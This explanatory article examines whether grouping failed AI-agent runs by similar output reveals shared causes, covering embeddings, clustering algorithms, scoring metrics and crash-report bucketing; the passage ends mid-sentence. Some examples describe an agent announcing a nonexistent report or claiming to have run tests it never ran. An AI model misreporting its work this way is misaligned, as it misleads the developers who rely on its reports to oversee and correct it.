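# Whether grouping AI failures by similar output finds their shared causes

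## Failures, causes and the two ways of grouping wrongly

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Developers who test agents collect more failed runs than anyone can read, so they use software to group the failures by similarity. They often treat each group as one problem with one cause, but this inference can be wrong.

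Suppose an agent is asked to compute some figures and save them in a report, and every run in a batch ends with no report file. In some runs, the agent finished the computation and stopped without trying to save the file. In others, it tried but the write failed. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of failures to explain why an outcome is a poor guide to a diagnosis. The automatic checker returns the same verdict for every run. The transcripts (full records of the input, what the agent wrote and what it did) also share most of their text, because the task and the computation were alike. But the first failure calls for better instructions about delivering the file and the second for a repaired file system, and neither fix helps with the other failure.

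Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give some idea of how often this happens. They took 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, gave each run labels for its symptoms, and separately traced where the error had entered. The label "incorrect verification" fitted 44 runs. Behind it lay 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task briefs. Each of the ten commonest labels covered between 4 and 11 different origins, where an origin is a combination of the phase of the run and the part of its state that went wrong. A language model did the annotation and nobody has yet checked it against human annotators, so the exact counts may move. (A symptom label is also coarser than a cluster of whole transcripts, so the numbers don't carry over directly.)

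### Who groups failures, and what they decide

Cloud companies now sell failure grouping as a feature. Google Cloud's *Analyze evaluation results and failure clusters* recommends that developers generate the clusters, open individual runs, identify the root cause, change the agent's instructions or tool definitions, and run the evaluation again. Microsoft says that cluster analysis in its Foundry platform "surfaces which failures share root causes", so developers can start with the fixes that matter most. This is a stronger claim, because it implies that the clustering itself identifies shared causes, whereas Google's workflow leaves that step to the developer.

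The benchmark *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, also groups failures. A language model describes the earliest clearly wrong step in each failed run, people help sort those descriptions into recurring failure modes, and another model call assigns each failure to a mode.

People use such groups, among other things, to decide what to fix first, usually by group size. In its triage guidance, Microsoft treats configuration problems in one area as a systemic gap when they make up 80% or more of the failures, and advises working on that area rather than repairing individual test cases.

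Groupings also determine how many problems a system appears to have. Huang and colleagues count 35 groups of failures for the model GLM-5 and 6 for its successor GLM-5.2, both running in the same harness (the program around a model that manages its context and ends the run). They warn that the two counts are not a matched comparison, because their search adapted to each agent, so the drop does not show that 29 problems were solved. The count also depends heavily on the grouping rule. On one set of 961 failures, their full method produced 505 groups. It produced only 23 when they removed a single constraint, which requires the failures in each group to be more similar to each other than to any failure outside it.

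Grouping by similar output can also mislead an auditor about whether an incident is new. If a failure with a new cause is placed in an old group, the auditor may file it under a known problem and stop looking. The auditor may also open an investigation into something the developer already understands, because the failure didn't fit any existing group.

### From transcripts to clusters

Software can't compare the meaning of two transcripts directly, so most grouping tools begin by turning text into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, arranged so that texts the model treats as alike get similar lists. Of the two current models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, the smaller produces 1,536 numbers and the larger 3,072. Both accept at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), which a long agent run easily exceeds, so many tools embed something shorter than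 the transcript. Huang and colleagues embed a language model's summary of the failure, together with the cause, trigger and correction it proposes. Two failures can then get similar embeddings because the language model *described* them alike.

The numbers in each embedding are the coordinates of a point, and the distance between two points is used to estimate how different the two texts are. Two common measures are cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the lines from the origin to each point, and straight-line distance. OpenAI scales its embeddings so that every point is the same distance from the origin, which makes both measures rank pairs of texts by closeness in the same order.

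A small distance between two texts doesn't show *why* they are close. For example, an OpenAI demonstration sorts 1,000 food reviews into four clusters: one about dog food, one of negative reviews and two of positive reviews. The first cluster reflects a topic and the other three reflect a mood, so an angry review of dog food could belong in two of them. The same thing happens with failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding the weaknesses of language models, avoids embeddings of the prompt alone because they tend to cluster by topic and so mix distinct error mechanisms within the same task.

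Once the failures are points, a clustering algorithm groups them without being told the correct groups. The best-known algorithm is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. According to scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the method suits compact, rounded clusters, handles elongated ones badly, and can give different answers from different starting positions. For failures, choosing *k* is a bigger problem, because the developer is usually trying to find out how many distinct problems there are. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *GPTrace* for software crashes, where the right number could be anywhere from one to the number of crashes. Crashes are a useful comparison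 because researchers often know which bug caused each one. K-means also assigns every point to a cluster, so a one-off failure ends up grouped with unrelated ones.

Density-based methods drop both requirements. The documentation of hdbscan, a Python library for the algorithm HDBSCAN, compares clusters to islands of higher density in a sparse sea. The algorithm estimates the density around each point from the distance to one of its near neighbours. It then moves points in sparse areas further from all the others, so that a stray point between two islands is less likely to join them. Next, it links all the points into one network with the shortest possible links and cuts the longest links first, which breaks the network into smaller and smaller pieces. The algorithm keeps as clusters the pieces that meet a minimum size and hold together over a wide range of distances, and marks the leftover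 points as noise. The user sets the minimum size but not the number of clusters. With a minimum of five, a problem that occurred three times can't have a cluster of its own. Herter and colleagues set the minimum to two, because some bugs may produce only a single crash, and count each noise point as a separate cluster.

Neither algorithm receives any information about causes. A dense region is evidence only that some texts resemble one another, so any further conclusion, such as a shared cause, needs other evidence.

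### Four meanings of "same cause"

Here, a cause is a factor whose removal or change would prevent the failure. Nearly every failure has several, so two people can agree on all the facts of two failures and still disagree about whether the failures have the same cause.

Developers mostly care whether two failures have the *same fix*, meaning one change that stops both. The answer depends on which changes they are considering. Suppose the harness checks for the report file at the end of every run and sends the agent back if the file is missing. This check fixes both the run where the agent stopped early and a run whose write failed because of a temporary network fault. The two failures therefore count as one problem if the developer can add the check, but as two if the developer can only rewrite the agent's instructions.

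Two failures can also have the *same triggering condition*, meaning that both arise in the same circumstances, such as a task that demands a file after a long computation. Huang and colleagues rightly record the trigger and the corrective action as separate fields of each explanation, because one trigger can set off errors that need different corrections. They test a proposed trigger by building new tasks that keep it but change the domain, data or file format, then checking whether the same error recurs.

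Two failures have the *same internal mechanism* when the same processing inside the model produces both. A transcript contains only the results of that processing, so evidence about mechanisms has to come from the model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are networks that help provide this evidence by rewriting the activity as a small number of active components.

Finally, two failures can have the *same origin in training*. For example, a training process that rewarded confident final messages could teach a model both to announce a finished report that doesn't exist and to claim that it ran tests it never ran. The transcripts and triggers would be quite different, so a developer patching the agent's instructions would see two problems, but one correction to the reward might prevent both.

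So a group can be right in one sense and wrong in another, and "these failures share a root cause" is incomplete unless the sense is specified. The definition matters even within a single run. Human annotators of Who&When, a public collection of failed agent runs, marked the decisive step in each run, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues instead marked the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. Both are sensible definitions of "cause", but the marked steps matched in 40 of 88 runs. Wang and colleagues' step came earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. The same clusters could therefore score well against one set of labels and badly against the other.

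### Scoring a grouping

To check whether clusters match causes, an evaluator needs cause labels, which are judgements, made independently of the clustering, of what caused each failure. Clusters can fail to match causes in two ways. *Over-merging* puts failures with different causes in one cluster, while *over-splitting* spreads failures with the same cause over several clusters.

Suppose an evaluator has 12 failures, and in each one the report is missing. In 6 the agent stopped before saving (cause A), in 4 the write failed (cause B), and in 2 the agent saved the report to the wrong folder (cause C). The software returns three clusters. Cluster 1 holds 5 failures from A and all 4 from B, cluster 2 holds the remaining failure from A, and cluster 3 holds both from C. Cluster 1 is over-merged because it combines two causes, and cause A is over-split because its failures are in two clusters.

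The errors have different consequences. A developer who reads one transcript from cluster 1 will probably see an agent stopping early, fix that, close the ticket for all nine failures, and leave the write failures in place. Cluster 2 causes the developer some duplicate work. Herter and colleagues, choosing among clusterings of acceptable quality, nonetheless prefer the one with the fewest clusters, reasoning that a bug missed in one round of testing is likely to turn up in the next. That is reasonable when testing is continuous and takes few resources, but less so for an auditor who can examine a system only once.

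Purity measures over-merging. For each cluster, count the failures that belong to its commonest cause, add up the counts, and divide by the total number of failures. Write $N$ for that total, $L_i$ for the set of failures with cause $i$, and $C_j$ for the set in cluster $j$. In a form equivalent to the one that Herter and colleagues use:

$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i |L_i \cap C_j|$$

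In the example this is (5 + 1 + 2)/12 = 8/12, or 67%. Inverse purity measures over-splitting and runs the other way. For each cause, find the cluster that holds most of its failures, and count those:

$$\text{Inverse purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j |L_i \cap C_j|$$

That gives (5 + 4 + 2)/12 = 11/12, or 92%. The F-measure combines the two concerns in a single number. It finds the best-matching cluster for each cause, scores the match between 0 and 1, and averages the scores with larger causes counting for more:

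$$F = \sum_i \frac{|L_i|}{N}\,\max_j \frac{2\,|L_i \cap C_j|}{|L_i| + |C_j|}$$

Cause A matches cluster 1 best and scores 10/15, cause B also matches cluster 1 and scores 8/13, and cause C scores 1. Weighted by 6, 4 and 2, these average to about 0.71. (Another common recipe takes the harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity, which would give 0.77 here, so F-measures from different studies are comparable only if the formula is the same.)

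Two useless groupings of the same 12 failures show why nobody should report purity or inverse purity alone:

| Grouping | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three clusters above | 67% | 92% | 0.71 |
| One cluster per failure | 100% | 25% | 0.39 |
| A single cluster | 50% | 100% | 0.55 |

Putting each failure in its own cluster gives perfect purity because no cluster can mix causes, but it saves the developer no reading. Inverse purity is perfect when all the failures are in one cluster, since no cause can be split, but that grouping contains no information.

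The scores can miss poor groupings even when an evaluator reports all of them. If one cause accounts for 80% of the failures, putting every failure in a single cluster gives a purity of 80%. For each cause, inverse purity counts only the failures in the cluster that holds the most of them. Suppose a cause has ten failures and six of them form their own cluster. All three scores are the same whether the other four form one more cluster or four separate ones, although the developer has three more groups to read in the second case.

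The formulas also assume that each failure has exactly one cause. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs. An evaluator who must choose one label for such a run will mark some defensible groupings as mistakes.

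## When similar outputs imply a shared cause, in theory

Clusters of similar outputs can match the causes of failures only if a change of cause alters the output more than the other differences between runs do.

### The distance condition

Three things shape the transcript of a failed run: the cause of the failure, the context (the task, its subject, the tools, the language of the files) and chance, because language models pick their words partly at random. Suppose that each adds its own part to the embedding $x$:

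$$x = a_{\text{cause}} + b_{\text{context}} + e$$

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, describe documents in general with a similar sum of the content a researcher cares about, known unwanted influences, unknown ones and noise. Real embeddings may not be such simple sums. For example, the same cause can look different in different tasks, which usually makes causes harder to recover.

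Suppose also that causes and contexts move the embedding in directions at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the average squared distance between runs $i$ and $j$ is then

$$D_{ij} = A_{ij} + B_{ij} + v$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the cause parts, which is zero if the causes are the same, and $B_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the context parts. Chance adds $v$, which is equal for all pairs if chance is equally strong in every run.

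For clusters to match causes, runs with the same cause have to lie closer together than runs with different causes. The hardest comparison is between two runs that share a cause but come from very different contexts, at $B + v$, and two runs that share a context but have different causes, at $A + v$. The condition is therefore

$$\min A > \max B$$

where the minimum is over pairs of different causes and the maximum over pairs of contexts. Chance cancels on average, but a lot of it still blurs the gap.

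Now suppose, using invented numbers, that a change of context adds 1.0 to the distance between two outputs and a change of cause adds only 0.3. Ignoring chance, two failures with the same cause in different contexts are 1.0 apart, and two with different causes in the same context are 0.3 apart. With two causes, two contexts and equal numbers of each combination, the failures sit at the corners of a rectangle, with context changing along the long side and cause along the short side.

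If the developer asks k-means for two clusters, it will split the rectangle by context, because the average squared distance from a point to its cluster's centre is 0.075 for that split and 0.25 for a split by cause. Each cluster is half one cause and half the other, so purity and inverse purity are both 50%. Asking for four clusters gives the four corners, which raises purity to 100% but splits each cause across two clusters. No choice of *k* produces clusters that match the two causes. HDBSCAN also fails to find them. It cuts the longest links first, so it separates the contexts and then the causes inside each context, and no cluster at any stage contains all the failures of one cause and nothing else.

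If the condition holds, any cutoff between $\max B + v$ and $\min A + v$ separates same-cause pairs from the rest, so the causes are easy to recover. But the developer has to know where to set the cutoff. Huang and colleagues have a language model judge whether the failures in each pair share a mechanism, using a sample of pairs that covers the whole range of similarity. These judgements rest on the written explanations of the failures, so they aren't independent evidence about causes.

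Even if each failure is more similar to everything in its own group than to anything outside it, the similarities may not determine the correct grouping when the cutoff differs from group to group. Balcan, Blum and Vempala show this in *Clustering via Similarity Functions* with documents about tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and AI. Documents on the same subject have similarity 1, documents on different sports or different computing subjects have similarity 1/2, and all other pairs have similarity 0. Someone who wants three clusters could merge either the two sports or the two computing subjects. Both groupings meet the requirement, so the similarities can't show which one is correct, but they do determine a tree of nested clusters that contains both.

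### What cleaning the text can repair

A developer whose failures don't meet the condition can try to change the distances, most obviously by summarising each failure. If the summaries leave out the subject of the task, the context term might fall from 1.0 to 0.2 while the cause term stays at 0.3, and the failures would then cluster by cause. But if the transcript doesn't reveal the cause, the language model that writes the summary has to guess it. *ProbeLLM* changes the cause term instead, by joining the error to the question before embedding.

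Subtracting the average embedding from every failure's embedding leaves the distances between them unchanged. If the average is $m$, then $(x_i - m) - (x_j - m) = x_i - x_j$. Cosine similarities do change, which can help when all the texts resemble one another for an uninteresting reason. Huang and colleagues, for example, reduce a direction that their embeddings share only because every text describes an agent failure. But the trouble in the rectangle comes from differences between contexts, which subtracting the average does not remove.

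Subtracting a separate average for each context removes the context term if each cause accounts for the same share of failures in every context. Suppose instead that cause A accounts for 90% of the failures in context 1 and cause B for 90% in context 2. After the subtraction, A-failures from context 1 and B-failures from context 2 are only 0.012 apart in squared distance, while A-failures from the two contexts are 0.19 apart. So 90% of all failures end up very close together despite having two different causes.

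Fan and colleagues tested a more careful kind of removal on newspaper articles, congressional bills and executive orders about 21 policy topics. Before removal, the clusters partly reflected where a text came from. Removing the linear trace of the source made the clusters match the topics better for all ten embedding models they tried. The best purity rose from 0.33 to 0.48, but more than half of the documents still didn't belong to their cluster's most common topic. The method also needs a label for whatever it removes, so it can't remove unlabelled influences. Removing the news outlet didn't improve the results for a collection with dozens of outlets and few articles from most of them. Collections of agent failures often have a similar structure, with many tasks and a handful of failures in each.

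Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tried to remove context without using labels, and found that removing more isn't always better. On policy documents like those above, one method hid the source better than another but matched the topics less well, with a purity of 0.26 against 0.32. On Swiss court summaries in three languages, a small neural network could still identify the language well, even after removal with the true language labels. They didn't test cases where context and content are correlated, as in the 90% example. Such correlation is probably common among failures, since some tasks make particular mistakes more likely.

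### Causes that leave the same record

Different causes can also produce the same output, unlike in the cases so far, where a change of cause always changed the output a little. Suppose an agent tries to save a report and gets the message "permission denied". The folder may have a wrong setting, or a security program may be blocking everything the agent tries to write. The agent gets the same message either way, so it reacts the same way, apart from chance.

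Write $P(y \mid c, t)$ for the probability that cause $c$ in context $t$ produces the record $y$. Suppose that $P(y \mid c_1, t) = P(y \mid c_2, t)$ for every record and every context the developer has observed. Bayes's rule then gives

$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid y, t)}{P(c_2 \mid y, t)} = \frac{P(y \mid c_1, t)}{P(y \mid c_2, t)} \cdot \frac{P(c_1 \mid t)}{P(c_2 \mid t)} = \frac{P(c_1 \mid t)}{P(c_2 \mid t)}$$

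Reading the record leaves the odds exactly where they were. An embedding or a summary is a function of the record, so it too has the same distribution under both causes, and no function of the outputs can separate them. A better embedding model won't help, and neither will a million more transcripts from the same contexts. (The context itself may still be informative. If the security program arrived on a Tuesday, the date of a run is a clue.)

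A new kind of observation does help. The developer can correct the folder's setting and run the agent again, or ask it to save somewhere else, and see which failures disappear. The developer can also look inside the system. In this case, reading the security program's log would be enough to identify the cause. For causes that lie in the model, the developer can examine its internal activity.

Causes that produce nearly identical records are almost as hard to tell apart as causes that produce identical ones. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of records that two equally common causes produce, which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. No rule can assign records to the right cause with an average accuracy above $(1+\delta)/2$. At $\delta = 0.2$, the ceiling is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Coarse records make the causes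 even harder to distinguish. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), an analysis of problems that users reported with open-source language models, the most common root cause of crashes accounted for only 34.6% of them.

### Groups that overlap or cross

An agent might run out of time before saving its report, both because its search tool is slow and because its instructions tell it to save only at the end. Fixing either problem would have produced the report, so the run belongs with the other slow-tool failures and with the other save-at-the-end failures, but a partition puts each run in only one group.

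Soft clustering, which gives each failure a degree of membership in every cluster, doesn't quite solve this. The degrees normally add up to 1, so a failure split evenly between two clusters could have two causes, or one cause that the method can't determine. A table with a yes-or-no column for each cause works better. It can also record a run with two faults that would each have been enough to prevent the report. The developer needs to know about both, because the report would still be missing if only one were repaired.

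Even failures with a single cause in each sense of the word can resist a single partition, because the senses disagree. Take four failures, with their triggers and their origins in training:

| Failure | Trigger | Origin in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announces a report that doesn't exist | Long task | Reward for confident messages |
| 2. Stops before saving the report | Long task | Reward for short runs |
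| 3. Claims to have run tests it never ran | Short task | Reward for confident messages |
| 4. Skips the tests and admits it | Short task | Reward for short runs |

Grouping the four failures by trigger puts 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while grouping them by origin puts 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both groupings are correct, but a clustering that matches one perfectly has a purity and inverse purity of only 50% against the other. A tree of nested clusters can't include both groupings, because {1, 2} and {1, 3} overlap without either containing the other.

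### Scores that need no labels

Developers who have no cause labels often judge a clustering by a score that they compute from the points alone. The best known is the silhouette. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

$$S = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the clustering's score is the average over all points. It can range from −1 to 1, and values near 0 indicate overlapping clusters. In the rectangle of two causes and two contexts, if chance adds 0.5 to every squared distance, the scores come out like this:

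| Grouping | Silhouette | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By context (2 clusters) | 0.38 | 50% | 50% |
| By context and cause (4 clusters) | 0.21 | 100% | 50% |
| By cause (2 clusters) | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect grouping has the lowest silhouette score, and another label-free score would not fix this. If we swap the names of the two factors, so that the cause adds 1.0 and the context 0.3, the right answer changes but no point moves. Any score that depends only on the points and their clusters therefore stays the same. Density-based scores, which are high when sparse gaps separate dense regions, work better for elongated clusters but have the same problem.

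This happens with real texts too. For the Swiss court summaries, Kiepura and colleagues chose the number of k-means clusters by silhouette score, then used those clusters in place of the language labels. The results matched those from the true labels to three decimal places. The best-scoring clusters were, in effect, German, French and Italian, though the summaries in all three languages covered the same rulings.

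Cell biologists have a similar problem, because they want to group cells by type, not by laboratory processing batch. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, note that compact, round clusters, which get high silhouette scores, have no meaningful connection to a cell's state. On data from a breast cell atlas, a silhouette-based measure of how well methods had removed batch differences ranked the worst result first.

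*Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) compared 26 label-free scores, including density-based ones, on a new collection of 16,177 artificial datasets, for which the researchers knew which group each point came from. They note that each score is defined around a type of cluster, and that anyone who uses the score presumes they want that type. A high rank in their benchmark is therefore good evidence that a score can find groups of a certain shape, but it would be evidence about causes only if each cause produced a group of that shape.

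*FailureScope* (2026), which groups benchmark tasks mainly by which language models fail them, reports a silhouette of 0.119 for its 25 clusters. Because that is low, the paper also shuffles each model's results 1,000 times, which preserves the model's pass rate but destroys the pattern of shared failures. The real clustering is well outside what pass rates alone could produce. This is a sensible test of whether models tend to fail on the same tasks, but it doesn't address why they fail.

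### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A well-known theorem might seem to rule out correct clustering altogether. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between points and return a partition. He proposed three properties that such a function should have:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
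- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the function returns it.
- Consistency: moving points in the same cluster closer together, and points in different clusters further apart, doesn't change the clusters.

No function has all three properties. If one did, richness would guarantee distances $d_1$ for which it puts every point in its own cluster, and distances $d_2$ for which it returns some other partition. Multiplying $d_2$ by a large enough number makes every distance exceed its counterpart in $d_1$, and by scale invariance the function must still return the other partition. But moving points in different clusters further apart also turns $d_1$ into these new distances, so by consistency the function must put every point in its own cluster, which is a contradiction.

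Any two of the properties are compatible. Fixing the number of clusters sacrifices richness, for example, and using a fixed distance as the cutoff sacrifices scale invariance. Many people would rather give up consistency. If a cluster of failed writes tightens into two separate lumps, a developer would want to see two clusters, and consistency forbids it. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) describes a way out along these lines, which lets clusters split and excludes the partition that puts every point on its own. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, prove that the conflict disappears if the output is a tree, because the tree can keep the old cluster and show the two new ones inside it. (It still can't show groups that cross.)

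The theorem implies less about grouping failures than its name suggests, because it isn't about causes. If the distance condition holds, grouping with a known cutoff recovers the causes exactly, and it hardly matters that this method isn't scale-invariant. If the condition fails, even a function with all three properties would group failures by distances that mostly reflect context. The theorem does show that every method of producing a partition lacks at least one of the three properties, so a developer needs a reason from outside the mathematics to prefer one method.

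### Clusters for a purpose

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that this reason must come from the purpose of the clustering. The same objects usually fall into real categories in many ways. Sociologists can define social classes by ownership, occupation, education or wealth, and their choice of variables determines which classes they find. Even complete knowledge of how the data arose may not determine the right clusters. One of Hennig's examples is a mixture of five bell-shaped distributions that has four peaks and, at a suitable density cutoff, three dense regions, so three, four and five are all defensible numbers of clusters. Researchers should therefore state what kind of cluster they want before they choose a method, rather than expect the data to determine it.

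Some groupings are still better than others, and Hennig agrees. Once a developer has decided to group failures that the same change to the instructions would stop, whether two failures belong together is a question of fact, and rerunning the agent can help answer it. Hennig also cautions that known classes may not form clusters in the data. A clustering may therefore score badly against cause labels because the causes aren't visible in the transcripts, even if the algorithm is fine.

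A good reply to most of this section is that many developers only want help with triage. Hennig distinguishes between clustering to discover real structure and clustering to divide data for practical reasons. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue in *Clustering: Science or Art?* that one should always judge a clustering by its end use. A developer with 5,000 failed runs and time to read 50 has a practical need. If the next step is to send every failed database task to the database team, clusters that follow context are the right ones.

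Clusters can help a reader find causes even when they don't match the causes. In the rectangle, reading one transcript from each of the four corner clusters always reveals both causes, even though these clusters split each cause in two. Four random transcripts miss one of the causes in 1 case out of 8. Reading one transcript from each of the two context clusters reveals both causes only half the time, which is no better than reading two at random. Even when clusters help a reader find causes, that doesn't justify closing every ticket in a cluster after fixing one failure, because that step depends on the failures sharing a cause.

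## Crash reports from software in use

Software companies were grouping millions of failures long before anyone tested AI agents. Programmers later fixed many of the bugs behind those failures, so the companies' records can be used to check whether the groups matched the causes.

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the largest of these services, Windows Error Reporting, which collected errors from about a billion computers. In the paper, an *error* is one event in which a program misbehaves, and a *bug* is the fault in the code that causes one or more errors. The service puts reports that probably come from the same bug into a "bucket". Ideally there would be one bug per bucket and one bucket per bug, which means 100% purity and 100% inverse purity. Glerum and colleagues know of no algorithm that achieves this.

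### How Windows sorts crashes

The user's computer chooses the first bucket by building a label from the name and version of the program, the module (file of code) that crashed, and the position of the failing instruction in that module. For over 90% of reports, the service already has enough data about the error and collects only the label. For the rest, it also requests a copy of part of the computer's memory, including the stack trace, a list of the functions that were active at the crash, most recent first. Microsoft's servers analyse the copy and may move the report to a new bucket.

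*DeepAnalyze* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a label that a server assigns to a crash: `MEMORY_CORRUPTION_c0000005_contoso.exe!WriteToChild`. It contains the type of problem, an error code, and the function that the software identifies as the cause, here `WriteToChild` in the program `contoso.exe`. Choosing that function is the hard part, because the function that crashed may only have received bad data from another one.

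As Glerum and colleagues explain, the software reads down the trace and gives each function a priority from 0 to 5. Routine functions that copy memory get 0, the core of Windows gets 1, most application code gets 4, and functions already known to cause errors get 5. It then assigns blame to the first function with the highest priority. So the label partly reflects what programmers believed about code in general before the crash. Shetty and colleagues report that the top function was to blame in 67% of 362,000 traces, but this figure is based on blame assigned by such rules rather than on confirmed causes.

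The server software had about 500 rules by 2009, and programmers added roughly one a week. Some rules split buckets, and in a sample of 300 million reports, splitting by the position of the failing instruction alone accounted for 68% of the 25 million buckets. Other rules merge buckets, and programmers wrote several of these after noticing that one bug had filled many buckets. For example, if a program calls a module that Windows has unloaded too early, the crash can occur at many positions, so one rule ignores the position.

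The buckets also depended on what the computer could record. Windows XP couldn't trace which thread (one of the sequences of instructions a program runs in parallel) was holding up a frozen program, so all freezes in the same version of a program went into one bucket.

### How often the buckets were wrong

Glerum and colleagues estimated over-splitting from a trial of Microsoft Office 2010 with 9,000 users inside the company:

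| Program | Total | Reports in a bug's second bucket | Reports alone in a bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 36.8% | 30.6% | 6.2% |
| Word | 28.1% | 19.3% | 8.8% |
| Excel | 21.6% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Outlook | 17.7% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

They count every lone report as an error because, in ten years of experience, real bugs had always occurred more than once. Their totals are not quite the upper bound they claim. Programmers discovered a second bucket for the same bug only by investigating it and recognising the bug, so the totals leave out duplicate buckets that nobody opened. Many small buckets could have gone unopened, since the least common quarter of reports occupied about 90% of all buckets.

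The evidence on over-merging is weaker. Glerum and colleagues say that it was much rarer, and report that improved rules later moved between 0.01% and 3.66% of each month's kernel crashes (crashes in the core of Windows) to other buckets. But this figure leaves out bugs that stayed in the same bucket because no new rule separated them. They also have reason not to worry much about over-merging, because once programmers fix the more common bug in a mixed bucket, reports of the other keep arriving and become easy to notice.

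*RETracer* (2016), another Microsoft system, reduced triage errors by working backwards through a program's instructions from the crash to find how each function on the trace contributed to it. In a manual analysis of 140 repaired bugs, it eliminated two thirds of the existing tool's errors.

In other cases the faulty code wasn't on the trace. Microsoft once received many reports of invalid memory use in the part of Windows that logs events. The traces pointed to Microsoft's own code, but 96% of the affected computers had a particular driver from another company, far more than its market share. That company then found the bug. The similarity between the traces was misleading, but the bucket was still useful because it let programmers compare the affected computers with all the others.

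The service sometimes provided something close to a counterfactual test. After a processor manufacturer released a fix for a fault that was crashing computers, reports fell to 20% of their peak within two days. Such a drop is much better evidence of a shared cause than any similarity between the reports.

### Why one Linux bug looked like several

Mu, Wu and colleagues, in *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2022), used repairs to check a much simpler rule, which gives crashes the same title if they occur in the same function and have the same type. The rule is from Syzbot, a system Google started that continuously runs generated programs on the Linux kernel to make it crash. The crashes come from test machines, but Linux developers handle them as part of their normal work.

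Mu and colleagues took all 2,526 titles that developers had marked as fixed between September 2017 and November 2020, which covered 3.24 million crash reports. They linked titles fixed by the same patch, which gave 1,686 bugs. Of the titles, 47.1% shared their bug with at least one other title. Only 21% of the bugs had more than one title, and most of those had two, but one had 45.

Linking titles by patch treats crashes with the same fix as having the same cause, which is fairly safe because Linux's policy is one bug per patch. It still involves some human judgement, since maintainers sometimes assign a patch to a title by hand because they expect a duplicate. To check the links and find out why the titles differed, five kernel experts spent about 2,400 hours on 120 of the duplicated bugs, which had 375 titles between them. They favoured severe and varied crashes, so the sample wasn't random.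 They rebuilt the kernels, reran the programs, and followed the corrupted data from the faulty code to the crash. They managed this for 109 bugs, and found that 5 of these had been grouped with titles that had the wrong patch.

Six factors had made one bug look like several. A bug could have more than one factor, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Factor | Share of 109 bugs | What changed the report |
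|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | 50.5% | Programs reached the faulty code by different routes |
| Thread interleaving | 16.5% | Parallel threads ran in a different order |
| Memory dynamics | 16.5% | Different data occupied the memory that the bug touched |
| Kernel versions and branches | 12.8% | The code around the bug differed |
| Different sanitizers | 11.9% | Different error detectors caught the bug at different points |
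| Inline function | 7.3% | The compiler had merged a function into its caller, so the crash appeared under the caller's name |

Under the distance condition, these all count as context or chance. Each was enough to change the function name or the crash type even though the bug stayed the same.

Splitting one bug's reports across several titles duplicates work and can also lead developers to the wrong fix. In one case, the kernel freed a piece of memory too early and then read it. Sometimes a smaller object had taken over that memory, so the error detector reported a read beyond the object's edge. Developers who had seen only this report thought the output was too long and released a patch that limited its length. They realised their mistake when they connected the report with a second title that correctly described the early freeing. Someone who reads one transcript from an over-split group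 of AI failures could misjudge the cause in the same way.

Mu and colleagues also compared two ways of finding duplicates among 400 reports, which form 717 pairs with the same bug and 79,083 pairs with different bugs. A standard measure of stack-trace similarity flagged 364 of the 717 duplicate pairs and 829 pairs with different bugs, so only 31% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates.

Their own method mostly changes the conditions of the crash. It reruns the program from one report with the other report's kernel version or error detector, stabilises the memory, or varies the timing of threads, and checks whether the crashes become the same. It also looks for functions that the compiler had merged, and compares the programs that triggered the crashes. Together these steps found 572 of the duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 10 others. All 10 mistakes came from comparing programs, which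 relies on a similarity score. That step also found 256 of the correct pairs, so the method still depended heavily on similarity.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers designed it after studying the same duplicated bugs. But the method also found 27 groups of duplicates among bugs that were still open, and a manual check of 20 groups found no false matches.

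The study deliberately leaves out over-merging, where one title covers several bugs. If developers fix one of the bugs, Syzbot keeps testing the patched kernel and reports the others. For example, one title about a memory leak covered several leaks in different drivers, and the reports continued after the first patch.

### Matching new crashes to known bugs

Engineers often need to know only whether a new crash belongs to a bug they already have on file. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *K-Detector*, built a tool to answer this for SAP HANA, a large database system, during testing before release. The tool replaces the functions on each stack trace with the components they belong to, of which SAP HANA has about 200, compared with some 400,000 functions. It then finds the longest sequence of components, $M$, that two traces share in the same order, and computes

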